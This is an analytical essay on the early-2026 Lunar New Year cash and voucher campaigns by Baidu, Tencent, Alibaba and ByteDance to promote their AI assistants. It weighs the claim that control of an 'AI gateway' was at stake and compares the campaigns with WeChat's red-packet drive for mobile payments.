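# What was at stake in China's 2026 Spring Festival battle of AI assistants

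## The February 2026 campaigns and the claim that a gateway was at stake

In the Spring Festival battle of AI assistants in early 2026, the Chinese technology companies Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance gave away cash, vouchers and prizes around the Lunar New Year holiday. People generally had to use a company's AI chat app to get them. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba together pledged 4.5 billion yuan (about $650 million), and ByteDance added cash and more than 100,000 prizes. The state news agency Xinhua described a race for control of the next "AI gateway" in *China's tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival offensive* (2026). One Chinese analyst likened the contest to the Battle of Midway.

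All four companies already had large businesses outside AI assistants. Tencent, which makes the assistant Yuanbao, owns WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China also use for payments. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, runs the shopping site Taobao, and its affiliate Ant Group runs Alipay, the other big payment service. ByteDance makes Doubao and owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Baidu makes Ernie and runs the country's main search engine.

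WeChat and Alipay are super apps, which combine messaging, payment, shopping and other firms' services in a single app. An agent is an assistant that can carry out tasks, such as placing an order and paying for it, as well as answer questions. In an example from Xinhua, a user types into Qwen that they want to see a film nearby, and the app recommends a cinema, books the seat through the ticketing service Taopiaopiao and takes payment through Alipay.

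An AI gateway (in Chinese *AI rukou*, literally "AI entrance") is the assistant through which a person starts most online tasks. Its owner can therefore decide which shops and services that person uses. In the cinema example, Alibaba has already chosen its own ticket seller, so the customer never compares sellers.

The campaigns were timed to the Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday, which is China's peak season for travel and shopping. In 2026, Lunar New Year's Day fell on 17 February. Asia Society's weekly briefing *China 5* pointed out that hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones during the holiday, socialising and making payments. Elders also give young people cash gifts called red packets, and Chinese internet companies had been sending these through apps since 2014 to win users for mobile payment.

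The companies also had many potential users left to attract. Zheng, in *ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Target Lunar New Year TV Galas*, cited official figures of 515 million users of generative AI in China by June 2025. That was twice as many as six months earlier but only 37% of the population, and Zheng judged that the first wave of adoption was largely over. According to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), the companies were targeting older people and residents of smaller cities, who had been slower to take up new technology.

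### Where the assistants stood before the holiday

Doubao had a large lead in weekly users. The research firm QuestMobile counted 155 million people using it in the week of 8 to 14 December 2025, as Li (2026) reported in *Tencent tests AI social networking*. DeepSeek, the assistant of a start-up of the same name, had 81.56 million and Yuanbao had 20.84 million. Ant Afu, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, was fourth with just over 10 million. Alibaba's main assistant, Qwen, was fifth.

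Alibaba's own figures looked much better. It said Qwen had passed 100 million monthly active users (different people who open an app in a month) around the end of the year, according to KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* (2026). Alibaba had given the app the Qwen name only in November. The monthly count and the QuestMobile ranking can both be right if most monthly users rarely came back. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, cited a Reuters report that Qwen had 7 million daily users just before its giveaway began. By those figures, about one in fourteen monthly users opened Qwen on a given day.

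Doubao's daily users were around half of its monthly users. Asia Society put its monthly users at about 163 million. ByteDance claimed more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2025, while the Reuters figures for early February imply about 81 million. Such counts are all uncertain, because they come from companies with an interest in them or from outside trackers that use their own methods. On either count, though, Doubao was already a daily habit for many people and Qwen was not, which matters because an assistant has to be a habit to serve as a gateway.

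Ernie is harder to rank. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that it had more than 200 million monthly users, which would have put it ahead of Doubao. Pekingnology explained that this number covers people who tapped the Ernie button inside Baidu's search app, so they are already among that app's roughly 700 million monthly users. According to KrASIA, Baidu planned it this way so that users could switch from search to Ernie with one tap, without downloading anything.

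These positions partly explain the sums that followed. Alibaba, which pledged the most, had a large nominal audience but little daily use. ByteDance was defending a lead, and it announced its cash offer last.

DeepSeek's success a year earlier explains much of the urgency. Over the 2025 holiday, the start-up's new model became hugely popular in China and abroad, and the established companies had to respond within weeks. Baidu announced in February 2025 that it would make Ernie free to ordinary users. Fortune (2025) reported the move in the context of a price war that new releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance had intensified the month before. Tencent built DeepSeek's model into Yuanbao. Yuanbao's daily users then rose tenfold, according to the summary attached to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026), but Caixin labels that summary as AI-generated,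 so the figure deserves some caution.

The companies seem to have concluded from DeepSeek's surprise that the holiday was the time to launch. Wallstreetcn's *China's large-scale model Spring Festival release kicks off* (2026) called that surprise "an industry textbook". ByteDance and Alibaba both timed new flagship models, Doubao 2.0 and Qwen 3.5, for the weeks around the New Year. Analysts were also waiting for a new model from DeepSeek, which gave the larger companies another reason to reach users early.

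A company could take the same precedent as proof that one holiday can remake the market, or that the result does not last. DeepSeek was the great success of the 2025 holiday, but by December it had about half of Doubao's weekly users. In 2024, according to KrASIA, the newcomer attracting attention was Kimi, a heavily advertised assistant from the start-up Moonshot AI. Chinese users had thus changed favourites twice in about two years.

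### The campaigns, from January to March

The companies began preparing before any of them named a sum. *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* (Zhang and Xing, 2025) reported that on 28 December 2025 the state broadcaster, China Media Group, announced Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, as the exclusive AI cloud partner of its Spring Festival Gala. The Gala is a variety show broadcast on Lunar New Year's Eve and is the country's most-watched programme. On 15 January Alibaba announced that it had connected Qwen to Taobao, its travel site Fliggy and other Alibaba services, which allowed Qwen to make purchases as well as discuss them.

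Baidu and Tencent both announced their giveaways on Sunday 25 January. Baidu's began the next day and offered 500 million yuan to people who used Ernie. Tencent promised 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao from 1 February. According to *Tencent to Roll out New AI-driven Social Feature for Its Yuanbao App* (Sun, 2026), Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told a staff conference on 26 January that the aim was to recreate the moment when WeChat's red packets took off eleven years before. Tencent started testing AI-assisted group chats in Yuanbao that day, so the giveaway and the new social feature were part of one plan.

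Yuanbao reached first place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store on the day its draw opened. Alibaba responded a day later, on 2 February, by pledging 3 billion yuan for a campaign starting on the 6th. That was three times Tencent's figure and twice what Tencent and Baidu had promised together. It was also the most Alibaba had ever put into a Spring Festival campaign, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026). Alibaba spread the money over food, drinks, travel and entertainment, much of it from its own businesses, whereas Tencent handed out cash.

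ByteDance had no cash plan on the day of Alibaba's pledge, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026). It announced one on 10 February. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) described cash giveaways and more than 100,000 prizes, including robots and cars, during the Gala on 16 February.

| Company and assistant | What it offered | When |
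|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie | 500 million yuan | 26 January to 12 March |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 1 to 17 February |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan | From 6 February, later extended |
| ByteDance, Doubao | Cash and more than 100,000 prizes | Centred on the Gala, 16 February |

Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) and the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK (2026) both give the same figures for the three cash pledges as the table. Some English reposts of Chinese articles show them ten times too large, probably because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million and a translator can easily add a zero. KrASIA wrote that industry observers described a 6 billion yuan race. If that figure is right, about 1.5 billion yuan came from ByteDance and from campaigns outside the three pledges. Pledges can also differ from actual spending. Morgan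 Stanley later estimated that the top apps spent more than $1.1 billion, which is higher still, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

Television mattered nearly as much as cash. ByteDance's Volcano Engine was the official partner of the national Gala, which reached 677 million viewers across platforms by midnight, according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). The producers showed ByteDance's consumer app, Doubao, far more than Volcano Engine, as Caixin's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) observed. Alibaba sponsored the galas of four provincial-level broadcasters, including Shanghai's, and Baidu worked with Beijing's. ByteDance may not have needed to announce a sum as large as Alibaba's, because it had access to an audience that no rival could buy that year.

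According to Caixin's timeline, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, summoned seven large platform companies on 14 February, before the holiday started. It told them to obey the rules on pricing and unfair competition and warned against "excessive competition". Tencent's campaign ended on 17 February as planned. Alibaba said that day that it would extend its promotions, so the warning evidently did not stop the giveaways.

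### What Xinhua said the prize was

Xinhua published its report on 3 February, two days after Tencent's draw opened and three days before Alibaba's vouchers. It said the companies were betting that 2026 would be the year when agents "evolve from novelties into indispensable daily tools". It described them as competing for people's attention and, beyond that, for control of the next-generation gateway. The agency compared the giveaways to the fight over digital payment more than a decade earlier, but argued that more was at stake this time because AI that could complete a task from start to finish would become the main portal for everything from ordering coffee to booking a holiday.

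Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, linked the race to the official drive to raise household spending, and it had reason to present a costly marketing fight as progress for the country. Its report is good evidence of how official media wanted readers to see the contest, but weaker evidence of what the companies believed, because it quoted no executive describing the bet in those terms.

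Other observers used similar language. Asia Society described a race to become the "default AI entrance", the first AI interface people open for daily needs, and KrASIA called Qwen Alibaba's main vehicle in the competition for a super-app entry point. The gateway idea was common, and Alibaba's conduct fits it well.

Tencent fits the gateway claim less well. Xinhua itself reported Ma's view that a one-size-fits-all "AI suite" may not be what users want. Zheng added that Ma had ruled out a central AI entrance in WeChat and preferred to let users decide where and when to switch AI features on. Ma was spending a billion yuan to make Yuanbao popular while declining to build such an entrance into the app Tencent's users already used. Tencent may have wanted a strong assistant mainly to stop anyone else from owning the gateway, which would be a reasonable motive but a different one from what Xinhua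 described.

Another problem with the gateway claim is that the experts Xinhua quoted were talking about AI agents built into the phone. Chen Jianguang, a partner at the accounting firm EY, predicted that such agents could push ordinary apps into the background. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that an agent at the operating-system level would become "the new gatekeeper of user access" once it controlled the flow of traffic. The red packets promoted apps that people download, or in Baidu's case a button inside one, and such apps depend on the phone's maker and on other apps in ways that an operating system does not. ByteDance came closest to what the experts described, because it had started limited sales of an AI phone, the Nubia M153, with Doubao built in. A company could therefore get the most downloads through a giveaway and still not gain the position that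 Chen and Sang described.

Xinhua also cautioned that subsidised user growth alone would not secure a lasting advantage, as DeepSeek's sudden rise had shown, and that long-term success would depend on real innovation and efficiency gains. This fits poorly with the comparison to the payment wars, which people remember as a case where subsidies worked.

The assistants brought in little income to offset the cost. Semafor's *Chinese AI apps turn to cash handouts to lure users* (2026) quoted an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, who said that the business models "still haven't been figured out" and that nobody was paying for the subscriptions on offer. A commentary in the Oman Observer, *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed*, was similarly skeptical about profits. The gateway was attractive partly because it offered a possible way to earn money from assistants without charging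 for them.

### The Midway comparison

The most dramatic version of the claim appeared on 10 February, the day ByteDance joined in. Semafor's *China's AI industry gears up for pivotal week* (2026), a short newsletter item, described Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance as long-standing rivals. It quoted "a Chinese tech analyst" who wrote that the fight over AI was more like the "'Battle of Midway' — a turning point in the bigger war". The analyst added, "Once lost, they might lose the entire future."

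Semafor gave neither the analyst's name nor the title of the piece, and searches in English and Chinese do not turn up the original. The analyst presumably wrote in Chinese, so the wording may be a translator's. It is unclear whether "they" means all the companies or only one or two the analyst thought were in danger. The quotation is useful as a clear statement of a view that others held more vaguely, but it has no particular authority as a forecast.

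In June 1942, at the naval battle of Midway in the Pacific, American aircraft sank four Japanese aircraft carriers, and the United States lost one. Japan never regained the initiative, although the war went on for three more years. Anyone who calls the holiday a Midway is claiming that a single battle decides the whole contest and that the loser cannot recover.

Japan could not recover because it could not replace carriers and trained aircrew nearly as fast as the United States could. The comparison holds only if something in the market for assistants is equally hard to replace. It is not clear that users are, since the apps are free, a person can keep all four on one phone, and a company that loses users in February can spend money to try to win them back in March. Habits, stored payment details or agreements with shops might be, if people and businesses set them up once and then leave them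 alone. The history of DeepSeek and Kimi shows no sign that users were locked in, but those two assistants mostly answered questions. An assistant that holds a person's address, wallet and order history could be harder to leave.

Put in terms that later evidence can confirm or refute, Xinhua and the unnamed analyst were making four claims:

- The holiday settled the order of the market. If so, the assistants in front at the end of February should still have been in front at the end of the year, and no company that fell behind should have caught up.
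- The people who came for the gifts stayed. The measure is retention, the share of users gained in a campaign who still open the app after it ends.
- Agents became daily tools during 2026. For this, people would have to order and pay through an assistant regularly and at their own expense, since a free drink shows only that they will do it once.
- The leading assistant's owner gained power over which shops and services people use. That requires outside businesses and rival platforms to let the assistant in, or to lose customers when they refuse.

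## What control of an AI gateway would be worth

The owner of an AI gateway would earn money mainly from the businesses that people reach through it. Tencent already earns money this way from WeChat, so its financial accounts are a good guide to what the four companies hoped to win or feared losing.

### How a super app makes money

WeChat is free to use, but it supports much of Tencent's income from advertising, merchants and payments. Tencent does not report the app as a separate business. WeChat and its mainland version, Weixin, together had 1.418 billion monthly active accounts at the end of 2025, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026).

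Tencent's advertising revenue was 145 billion yuan in 2025, up 19% from 2024. That is about 102 yuan per WeChat account, although some of the ads ran outside WeChat. Part of the growth came from what Tencent calls closed-loop ads, which take people who tap them straight to a shop or game inside WeChat. The shop or game is often a mini-program, a small app that an outside business builds to run in WeChat. These ads helped raise Tencent's ad prices, presumably because a customer who can buy immediately is worth more to the advertiser.

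Tencent also charges fees to merchants who sell through shops inside WeChat. These fees work much like a commission, so Tencent earns more from them as the merchants' sales grow. A platform's commission rate is the share of an order's value that it keeps.

Payment brings in little per purchase. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on its March 2026 results call that the company's mobile payment rates were already among the lowest in the world, which made competing with it on price "highly uneconomical". Payment is worth more for the loans and investment products it helps Tencent sell, because these are easier to sell to people who already keep a wallet with the company.

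Data makes the other lines more profitable. Lau described AI models that recommend videos using a longer record of each person's behaviour, and others that help target advertisements and assess borrowers.

Much of this income depends on people using WeChat before they buy something. If someone asked Doubao to find a restaurant and then paid with WeChat, Tencent would still collect its small payment fee but would lose the chance to show that person an advertisement.

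### What changes when an agent picks the shop

Without an AI agent, someone who wants a milk tea opens a delivery app they recognize and searches for one. The app shows a ranked list of shops, some of which may have paid for a high position. The customer looks at a few menus, notices a discount, chooses and pays. A business can compete at every stage by making its name familiar, buying a place in the list or designing a better page.

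Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) describes a customer typing "I want to order a milk tea" to Qwen. The assistant suggests drinks from nearby shops, and the customer picks one and says how they like it. The customer sees a few suggestions instead of a long list and doesn't need to tap the delivery app's icon. A shop still makes the tea and a courier still delivers it, but a shop gets the order only if the assistant suggests it.

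Of the two experts in Xinhua's report, Chen Jianguang predicted that apps would fade into the background, and Sang Jitao spoke of a new gatekeeper. The first could happen without the second. If people used several agents, or told an agent exactly which shop they wanted, they could see less of apps without any single company gaining much power over their choices.

If Sang is right, the agent's owner could favour its own shops, as Alibaba does when Qwen sends film-goers to Taopiaopiao. It could also charge other businesses for the customers it sends them. Tencent has said it intends to do this with Xiaowei, the assistant it began testing inside WeChat in June 2026. In *小微日活3000万*, the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) reported Lau's plan to charge merchants and service providers for matching one agent with another, and called the fee the commission of the agent era.

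Advertising is harder to carry over. A shopper can scroll past a paid result at the top of a list. But an agent's suggestion looks like advice, and people may stop trusting the agent if they learn that shops have paid for its suggestions. The gateway's owner would therefore have to decide how much trust to give up for income, and the gateway could end up with less advertising than the search page it replaced.

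Merchants have reason to worry about how an agent chooses among them. *小微灰度的第130天*, an October 2026 article that the technology site 钛媒体 labels as AI-generated, described the quality scores a mini-program needs before Xiaowei can use it, and said Tencent had not published how Xiaowei ranks the programs that qualify. It also said that a customer who never opens a shop's page sees none of its advertisements and may not know which shop filled the order. Given the label, the article's details need checking, but the last point follows from how agents work.

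The shift in power is partial for now, because Qwen users still pick the drink themselves and can go back to the delivery app if they dislike the suggestions. The gateway owner's power grows as people accept the first suggestion or let the agent decide.

### What one retained user might bring in

A simple formula gives the value of one user who came for a gift:

**Value = months kept × (orders per month × order value × commission rate + monthly advertising income − monthly computing cost) − subsidy**

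A US company could also charge for subscriptions. Lau said on the March call that American consumers would pay for them but that this income was not really available in China. *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year* (Jones, 2026) similarly contrasts Chinese giveaways with US firms' paid tiers.

Qwen gave each user a 25-yuan voucher, which The Information noted would buy a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee. The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a new user places four orders a month at 30 yuan each and Alibaba keeps 5%, or 6 yuan a month. Adding 1 yuan of advertising revenue and subtracting 2 yuan of computing costs leaves 5 yuan, so Alibaba recovers the cost of the voucher in five months. A user who stays for a year brings in 60 yuan, or 35 yuan after the voucher.

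The result is much worse once the calculation includes people who claimed a voucher and never ordered again. If 20 of every hundred people stay for a year and the rest leave at once, the hundred vouchers cost Alibaba 2,500 yuan and bring in 1,200. Alibaba would need about 42 of the hundred to stay to break even.

| Illustrative case | Income from a user who stays, before the voucher | Share of claimants who must stay |
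|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions, one year | 60 yuan | 42% |
| Orders of 60 yuan instead of 30 | 132 yuan | 19% |
| Users who stay do so for two years | 120 yuan | 21% |
| Computing costs 4 yuan a month instead of 2 | 36 yuan | 69% |
| Half the orders would have come through Alibaba's other apps anyway | 24 yuan | Cannot break even |

The voucher pays for itself only if enough claimants keep ordering. Larger orders or a higher commission rate would lower the share needed, but even if orders were twice as large, nearly one claimant in five would have to keep ordering for a year.

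The last row of the table shows a problem that good retention cannot fix. Alibaba already earns money when people shop on Taobao. If a loyal Taobao customer starts ordering the same things through Qwen, Alibaba gains little and has to pay for the computing. But if that customer would otherwise have gone to a rival's assistant, Alibaba keeps orders it would have lost. The value of a user therefore depends partly on what the company thinks would have happened without the campaign.

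Computing cost matters too. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) reports that the Alibaba unit that includes Qwen lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of the cost of running the app. Tencent chose a small model for Xiaowei to keep this cost down. Lau said in November that opening Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would still cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had cost earlier in the year, 卫夕指北 reported.

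Lau also roughly sized the possible gain, putting WeChat's existing income at several hundred billion yuan a year and saying that an extra 10% or 20% from AI would be a considerable sum. If "several hundred billion" means 300 billion, the gain would be 30 to 60 billion yuan a year, or about 21 to 41 yuan per account. That is close to the value of one or two Qwen vouchers, and the total is large only because WeChat has so many users. A company that won a few tens of millions of regular users in February would earn far less.

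### New income or protection

A company could spend money on an assistant to earn new revenue, or to stop customers from reaching its shops or messages through a rival's assistant. The second motive can justify a campaign even if the campaign itself loses money. If rival assistants took 1% of Tencent's advertising, Tencent would lose about 1.45 billion yuan of revenue a year, or about 840 million yuan of gross profit at its 2025 advertising gross margin of 58%. Preventing that loss for about 14 months would cover Yuanbao's entire giveaway.

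The giveaways were also small by these companies' standards. Tencent spent 41.7 billion yuan on selling and marketing in 2025 and a further 18 billion on Yuanbao and its own AI model, Hunyuan. Lau said in March that the company expected to more than double its investment in new AI products in 2026. By 王's account, Alibaba had spent 35 billion yuan on food delivery in a single quarter of 2025, more than ten times the 3 billion it put into its giveaway. At this scale, the companies could consider the campaigns worthwhile as insurance without being confident of a profit.

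Alibaba had the clearest plan for new income. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in the December-quarter results that putting the group's consumer services into Qwen had "generated significant new users and transactions" (Alibaba, 2026). By November, he was describing Qwen as a personal assistant that gets things done across more than 20 everyday settings (transcript in 中财网, *阿里巴巴电话会*, 2026). But many of those transactions may have come from people who already used Taobao, so protecting its existing business probably mattered more to Alibaba than Wu's words suggest. If shoppers started their searches in Doubao instead, Taobao could become one supplier among many.

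**Tencent**'s executives sounded more defensive. In a January speech to staff, Pony Ma called Alibaba's integration of Qwen "commendable" (Zheng, 2026, *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance's Doubao Phone*). He was much harsher about the Doubao phone, saying that recording people's screens and uploading the images to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" and that Tencent was "firmly opposed" to it. The safety risk Ma cited is real, but an assistant that can read the screen could also let people use WeChat through it without Tencent's consent. Alibaba's approach did not pose this threat because it mostly connects Alibaba's own services.

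Lau made a calmer version of the same case in March. He said that people's need for human contact and the closed nature of their conversations would protect WeChat from AI services, as they had from earlier competitors. If he fully believed this, he had little reason to fear those services or to pay for Yuanbao's popularity. By November, Tencent had heavily cut its spending on Yuanbao, and Lau conceded that the app had been less successful than expected. Tencent's plans for new income had moved to Xiaowei, which works inside WeChat. This is consistent with Tencent having funded Yuanbao as protection and later finding a better way to earn money.

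The evidence for ByteDance and Baidu is less direct because it comes from their businesses and outside analysts. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the Global Times that each company was building an assistant on its existing strength. According to *田丰:马年春节“十亿元红包”,抢夺AI电商新入口!* (李 and 张, 2026, published in Chinese and English), that strength was the video app Douyin for ByteDance and search for Baidu.

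**ByteDance** probably had the most to gain. It had the most popular assistant, Doubao, and no messaging business as dominant as WeChat to protect. If people let Doubao order for them, ByteDance could earn money from other companies' services, and its AI phone was an attempt to make that possible. But it also had to protect Douyin, which depends on people's attention.

**Baidu** had the most to lose. Lau argued that chatbots were "largely competing with search applications rather than with every other application". If so, they threaten Baidu's main business directly and WeChat much less. Putting Ernie inside the search app is a sensible way to protect the search business, but it makes Ernie less likely to become a gateway for people who do not already use Baidu.

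### Whether one assistant takes the market

The companies' spending to control a gateway makes most sense if one assistant ends up with most of the market. Inside Retail wrote that whichever chatbot became a daily habit "could evolve into China's next super app". Wang similarly said that whoever first taught people to ask AI before doing anything else would hold a ticket to the next era of the internet.

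WeChat came to dominate messaging through network effects: each new user makes the service more useful to the others. A person cannot easily leave WeChat if their family still uses it. Assistants lack this advantage for most tasks, because one person's use of Qwen doesn't improve anyone else's food order. There may be a weaker effect through merchants, since more users attract more shops, and more shops make the assistant more useful. But a shop can work with several assistants at once if the assistants' owners allow it.

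Lau's own ranking of network effects supports this distinction. He considered the links between people strongest, followed by those between people and content creators, then those between people and businesses. An assistant that places orders depends mainly on the weakest kind. Tencent seems to have seen this problem, because it was testing group chats in Yuanbao, which Lau said he expected to help keep users.

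Stored preferences and payment links are a better reason to expect a lasting winner. Michigan Public noted that if someone uses Alipay, Qwen already has their location and delivery address and can take payment with one tap. Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, thought the companies were using red packets to get people to connect their wallets to an agent during the holiday, so that later purchases would go through smoothly. An agent that also stored its user's preferences, such as avoiding sugar or always ordering for two, would save them a little more effort each time.

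These advantages can slow switching, but they probably can't prevent it. Entering an address and connecting a wallet takes a few minutes, and a company can pay people to do it, as all the companies had just done. Preferences take longer to rebuild, and they would matter more for an agent that manages someone's travel or medical appointments than for one that orders tea.

People can also use several assistants. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told Michigan Public that he had opened Qwen over the holiday because it was giving away milk tea. "After that, I didn't use it again," he said. He is only one user, but his behaviour was sensible, since he lost nothing by trying Qwen and then returning to Doubao. If many people act like him, assistants could divide the market by task, with Doubao used for questions and Qwen for shopping, and neither would be where people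 start most tasks.

The quality of the underlying model might separate the assistants more than habit does. Wu said in November that an app without a distinctive and stronger model of its own might struggle to keep users long term. 陈 (2026) reported in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型* that Wu also said apps built on the same model would be very easy to replace with one another. Yuanbao looked weak by that test in February because it relied partly on DeepSeek's model, which people could use for free in DeepSeek's own app. The argument suits Wu's company, Alibaba, which makes its own models. It also implies that a holiday lead lasts only until a competitor releases a better model.

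Ma cited individual needs and privacy as reasons to doubt a one-size-fits-all AI suite. Someone may be happy to let an assistant book a cinema seat but not want it to read their messages or know their bank balance.

Those who expect an "everything app" can reply that Ma's own company disproves his point, because well over a billion people use its all-in-one app, WeChat. People who already accept one app for chatting, paying and ordering might well accept one assistant too. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Michigan Public that Alibaba saw the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online and perhaps some of what they do offline.

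Ma can partly answer this, because WeChat gathers many businesses' services in one place but leaves users to decide which to open. An assistant that chooses for them requires more trust, and WeChat's success does not show that people will trust an assistant that much. Ma's view is also convenient for Tencent, which does best if assistants remain one feature among many in an app people already use.

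Lau went further than Ma on the March call. He said the chatbot had for a time looked like "the single entry point" for consumers, but newer agents were creating a decentralised order in which many companies could offer their own. These agents work with the files and tools on a person's own devices and can run on different models. He compared the change to the early internet, where people started with a browser and a search engine until phones brought many apps. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, did not foresee a monopoly either. He expected users to choose among models by price and performance.

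The history Lau described does not entirely support him. Phones brought many apps, but in China they also brought WeChat, which gathered many of those services back into one place. WeChat's rise suggests that a market can be open at one level and still leave room for a gatekeeper at another.

The phone is the most likely place for that to happen. People can install four assistants, but they may use whichever one answers when they press a button or speak to the phone, because reaching the others takes an extra step. Alibaba began pursuing this position in September 2026, when it launched a system to help phone makers build agents into their devices (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*). In November Wu said that Apple's built-in AI features, with Qwen deeply integrated, would reach Chinese users in December. Apple and the other phone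 makers would still decide which assistant came first on their devices, and could charge for it.

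## How earlier red-packet wars turned gifts into payment habits

The companies behind the 2026 giveaways were copying a method that had worked for mobile payment. Tencent launched WeChat Pay in August 2013, when Alipay dominated the market. Over the next two Lunar New Year holidays, millions of people linked bank cards to WeChat to exchange red packets. Many then used the same cards to pay for taxis, cinema tickets and shopping.

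### From a gift to a linked bank card

WeChat introduced its red packets in late January 2014, a few days before the Lunar New Year. A user chose a friend or a group chat, entered an amount and sent it. In a group, the sender could split, say, 10 yuan randomly among the first three people to tap. Everyone in the group could see how much each person got.

People could open a red packet with one tap. But they had to enter their bank details to send packets or withdraw the money they received, as Chan and Segal (2020) explained in *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*. The card then stayed linked, so people had already done the slowest part of their next payment. In *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year*, Girault (2015) reported that Liu Xingliang, chairman of a Beijing data company, thought people who had signed up were more likely to make spontaneous payments. People who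 had linked a card could also send packets, which gave each new recipient a reason to link one.

Senders funded the red packets with their own money. The average packet on New Year's Eve held 10.7 yuan, according to *Approaching 5 Million WeChat Users Participated in the Lucky Money Game* (Xiang, 2014). At that average, the 40 million packets usually counted for the holiday would have moved about 430 million yuan between users. According to Young's *Alibaba, Sina cast envious eyes on Tencent's 'Hongbao'*, Tencent apparently earned nothing from the packets themselves. It benefited because users linked their bank cards to WeChat.

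*Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly one gift leads to another, using 36 million WeChat packets from late 2015 and early 2016. WeChat splits most group packets at random, which let the researchers compare lucky recipients with unlucky ones. The first of five people to open a 10-yuan packet, for example, gets anything up to 4 yuan, and 2 yuan on average. For every extra yuan received, people sent about 0.18 yuan back to the group within a day. Nearly all of this effect came from more people sending packets rather than from people sending larger ones. The person with the largest share, whom WeChat marks for everyone to see, was especially likely to send the next packet.

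An effect of that size adds to giving but cannot sustain a chain by itself, because each round of gifts is less than a fifth the size of the one before. The New Year custom had to supply most of the gifts. The researchers also chose groups that already exchanged many packets, so their result describes how giving continued among existing users and is only weak evidence of how it recruited new ones. *Online Red Packets* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that money flowed on balance from older people to younger ones. This may have helped WeChat Pay, because older relatives who wanted to give had to link a card first.

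Sources agree on the main numbers for 2014, about 40 million packets and 8 million people, but not on what those people did. Pekingnology reports that more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a card over seven days. KrASIA's *WeChat Pay's Surprise Attack on Alipay Shows Tencent's Way of Product Design* describes them as people who received packets over nine days, and Girault describes them as people who exchanged packets within ten. The difference matters because someone could receive a packet and never withdraw the money. Young put the number who linked cards at 5 million, which is suspiciously close to the 4.82 million whom Tencent counted as taking part on New Year's Eve. The holiday probably produced several million linked cards, but the exact number is uncertain.

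A rumour at the time said the packets had brought in 100 million new payment accounts, which Xiang rightly doubted. Tencent passed 100 million accounts with linked cards only by the end of 2014, and that total included accounts on QQ, its older messaging app (Tencent, 2015). Even if all 8 million people linked a card during the holiday, they made up only about one in twelve of these accounts. Tencent credited the growth to red packets, which gave people a reason to link a card, and also to the wider range of things they could then pay for.

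### The 2015 Gala

Tencent took red packets to a much larger audience in 2015 through the Spring Festival Gala. At certain moments in the show, viewers shook their phones to win cash in WeChat. They did so 11 billion times, according to IMD's *The red envelope war*. *How WeChat redefined rituals in a digital multiplatform age* (Lu, 2015) also reports 11 billion interactions, along with 1 billion WeChat red-packet transactions that evening.

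This time Tencent and its advertisers supplied much of the money. China Trade News (2015) reported that WeChat was asking companies for at least 50 million yuan each to put their names on packets. Wu (2026) writes in *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻* that Tencent gave away 500 million yuan through the Gala, while Chan and Segal write of 500 million packets. KrASIA gives the total for the 2015 holiday as 1 billion yuan, while Lu counts 1 billion transactions. Some of these writers have probably confused yuan with packets.

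Chan and Segal write that Tencent paid just $8 million to sponsor the Gala and obtained the payment details of more than 200 million users, but they give no source and the claim is hard to check. An increase of that size is possible, since an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies put WeChat Pay's users at more than 400 million a year later. But 200 million could also be the total after the Gala, including the 100 million or so accounts that already had cards. In a 2019 study, Yuan and colleagues repeat a report that 55% of China's population exchanged packets that day. That would be about 750 million people, more than WeChat's 500 million monthly active accounts at the time.

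Red-packet use kept growing after the Gala. WeChat users sent 3.2 billion packets over the 2015 holiday and 32.1 billion over the 2016 holiday, when 516 million people took part, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China*. The article also cited a Barclays report that found people had started with gifts and transfers and were increasingly paying utility bills, shops and local services the same way.

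### Alipay's response

Alipay was far larger than WeChat Pay when the contest began. China Internet Watch (2014) reported that Alipay users made more than 100 million mobile payments during the 2014 holiday, and Alipay gave away 200 million yuan of its own that week. But it lacked a place where friends talked to each other.

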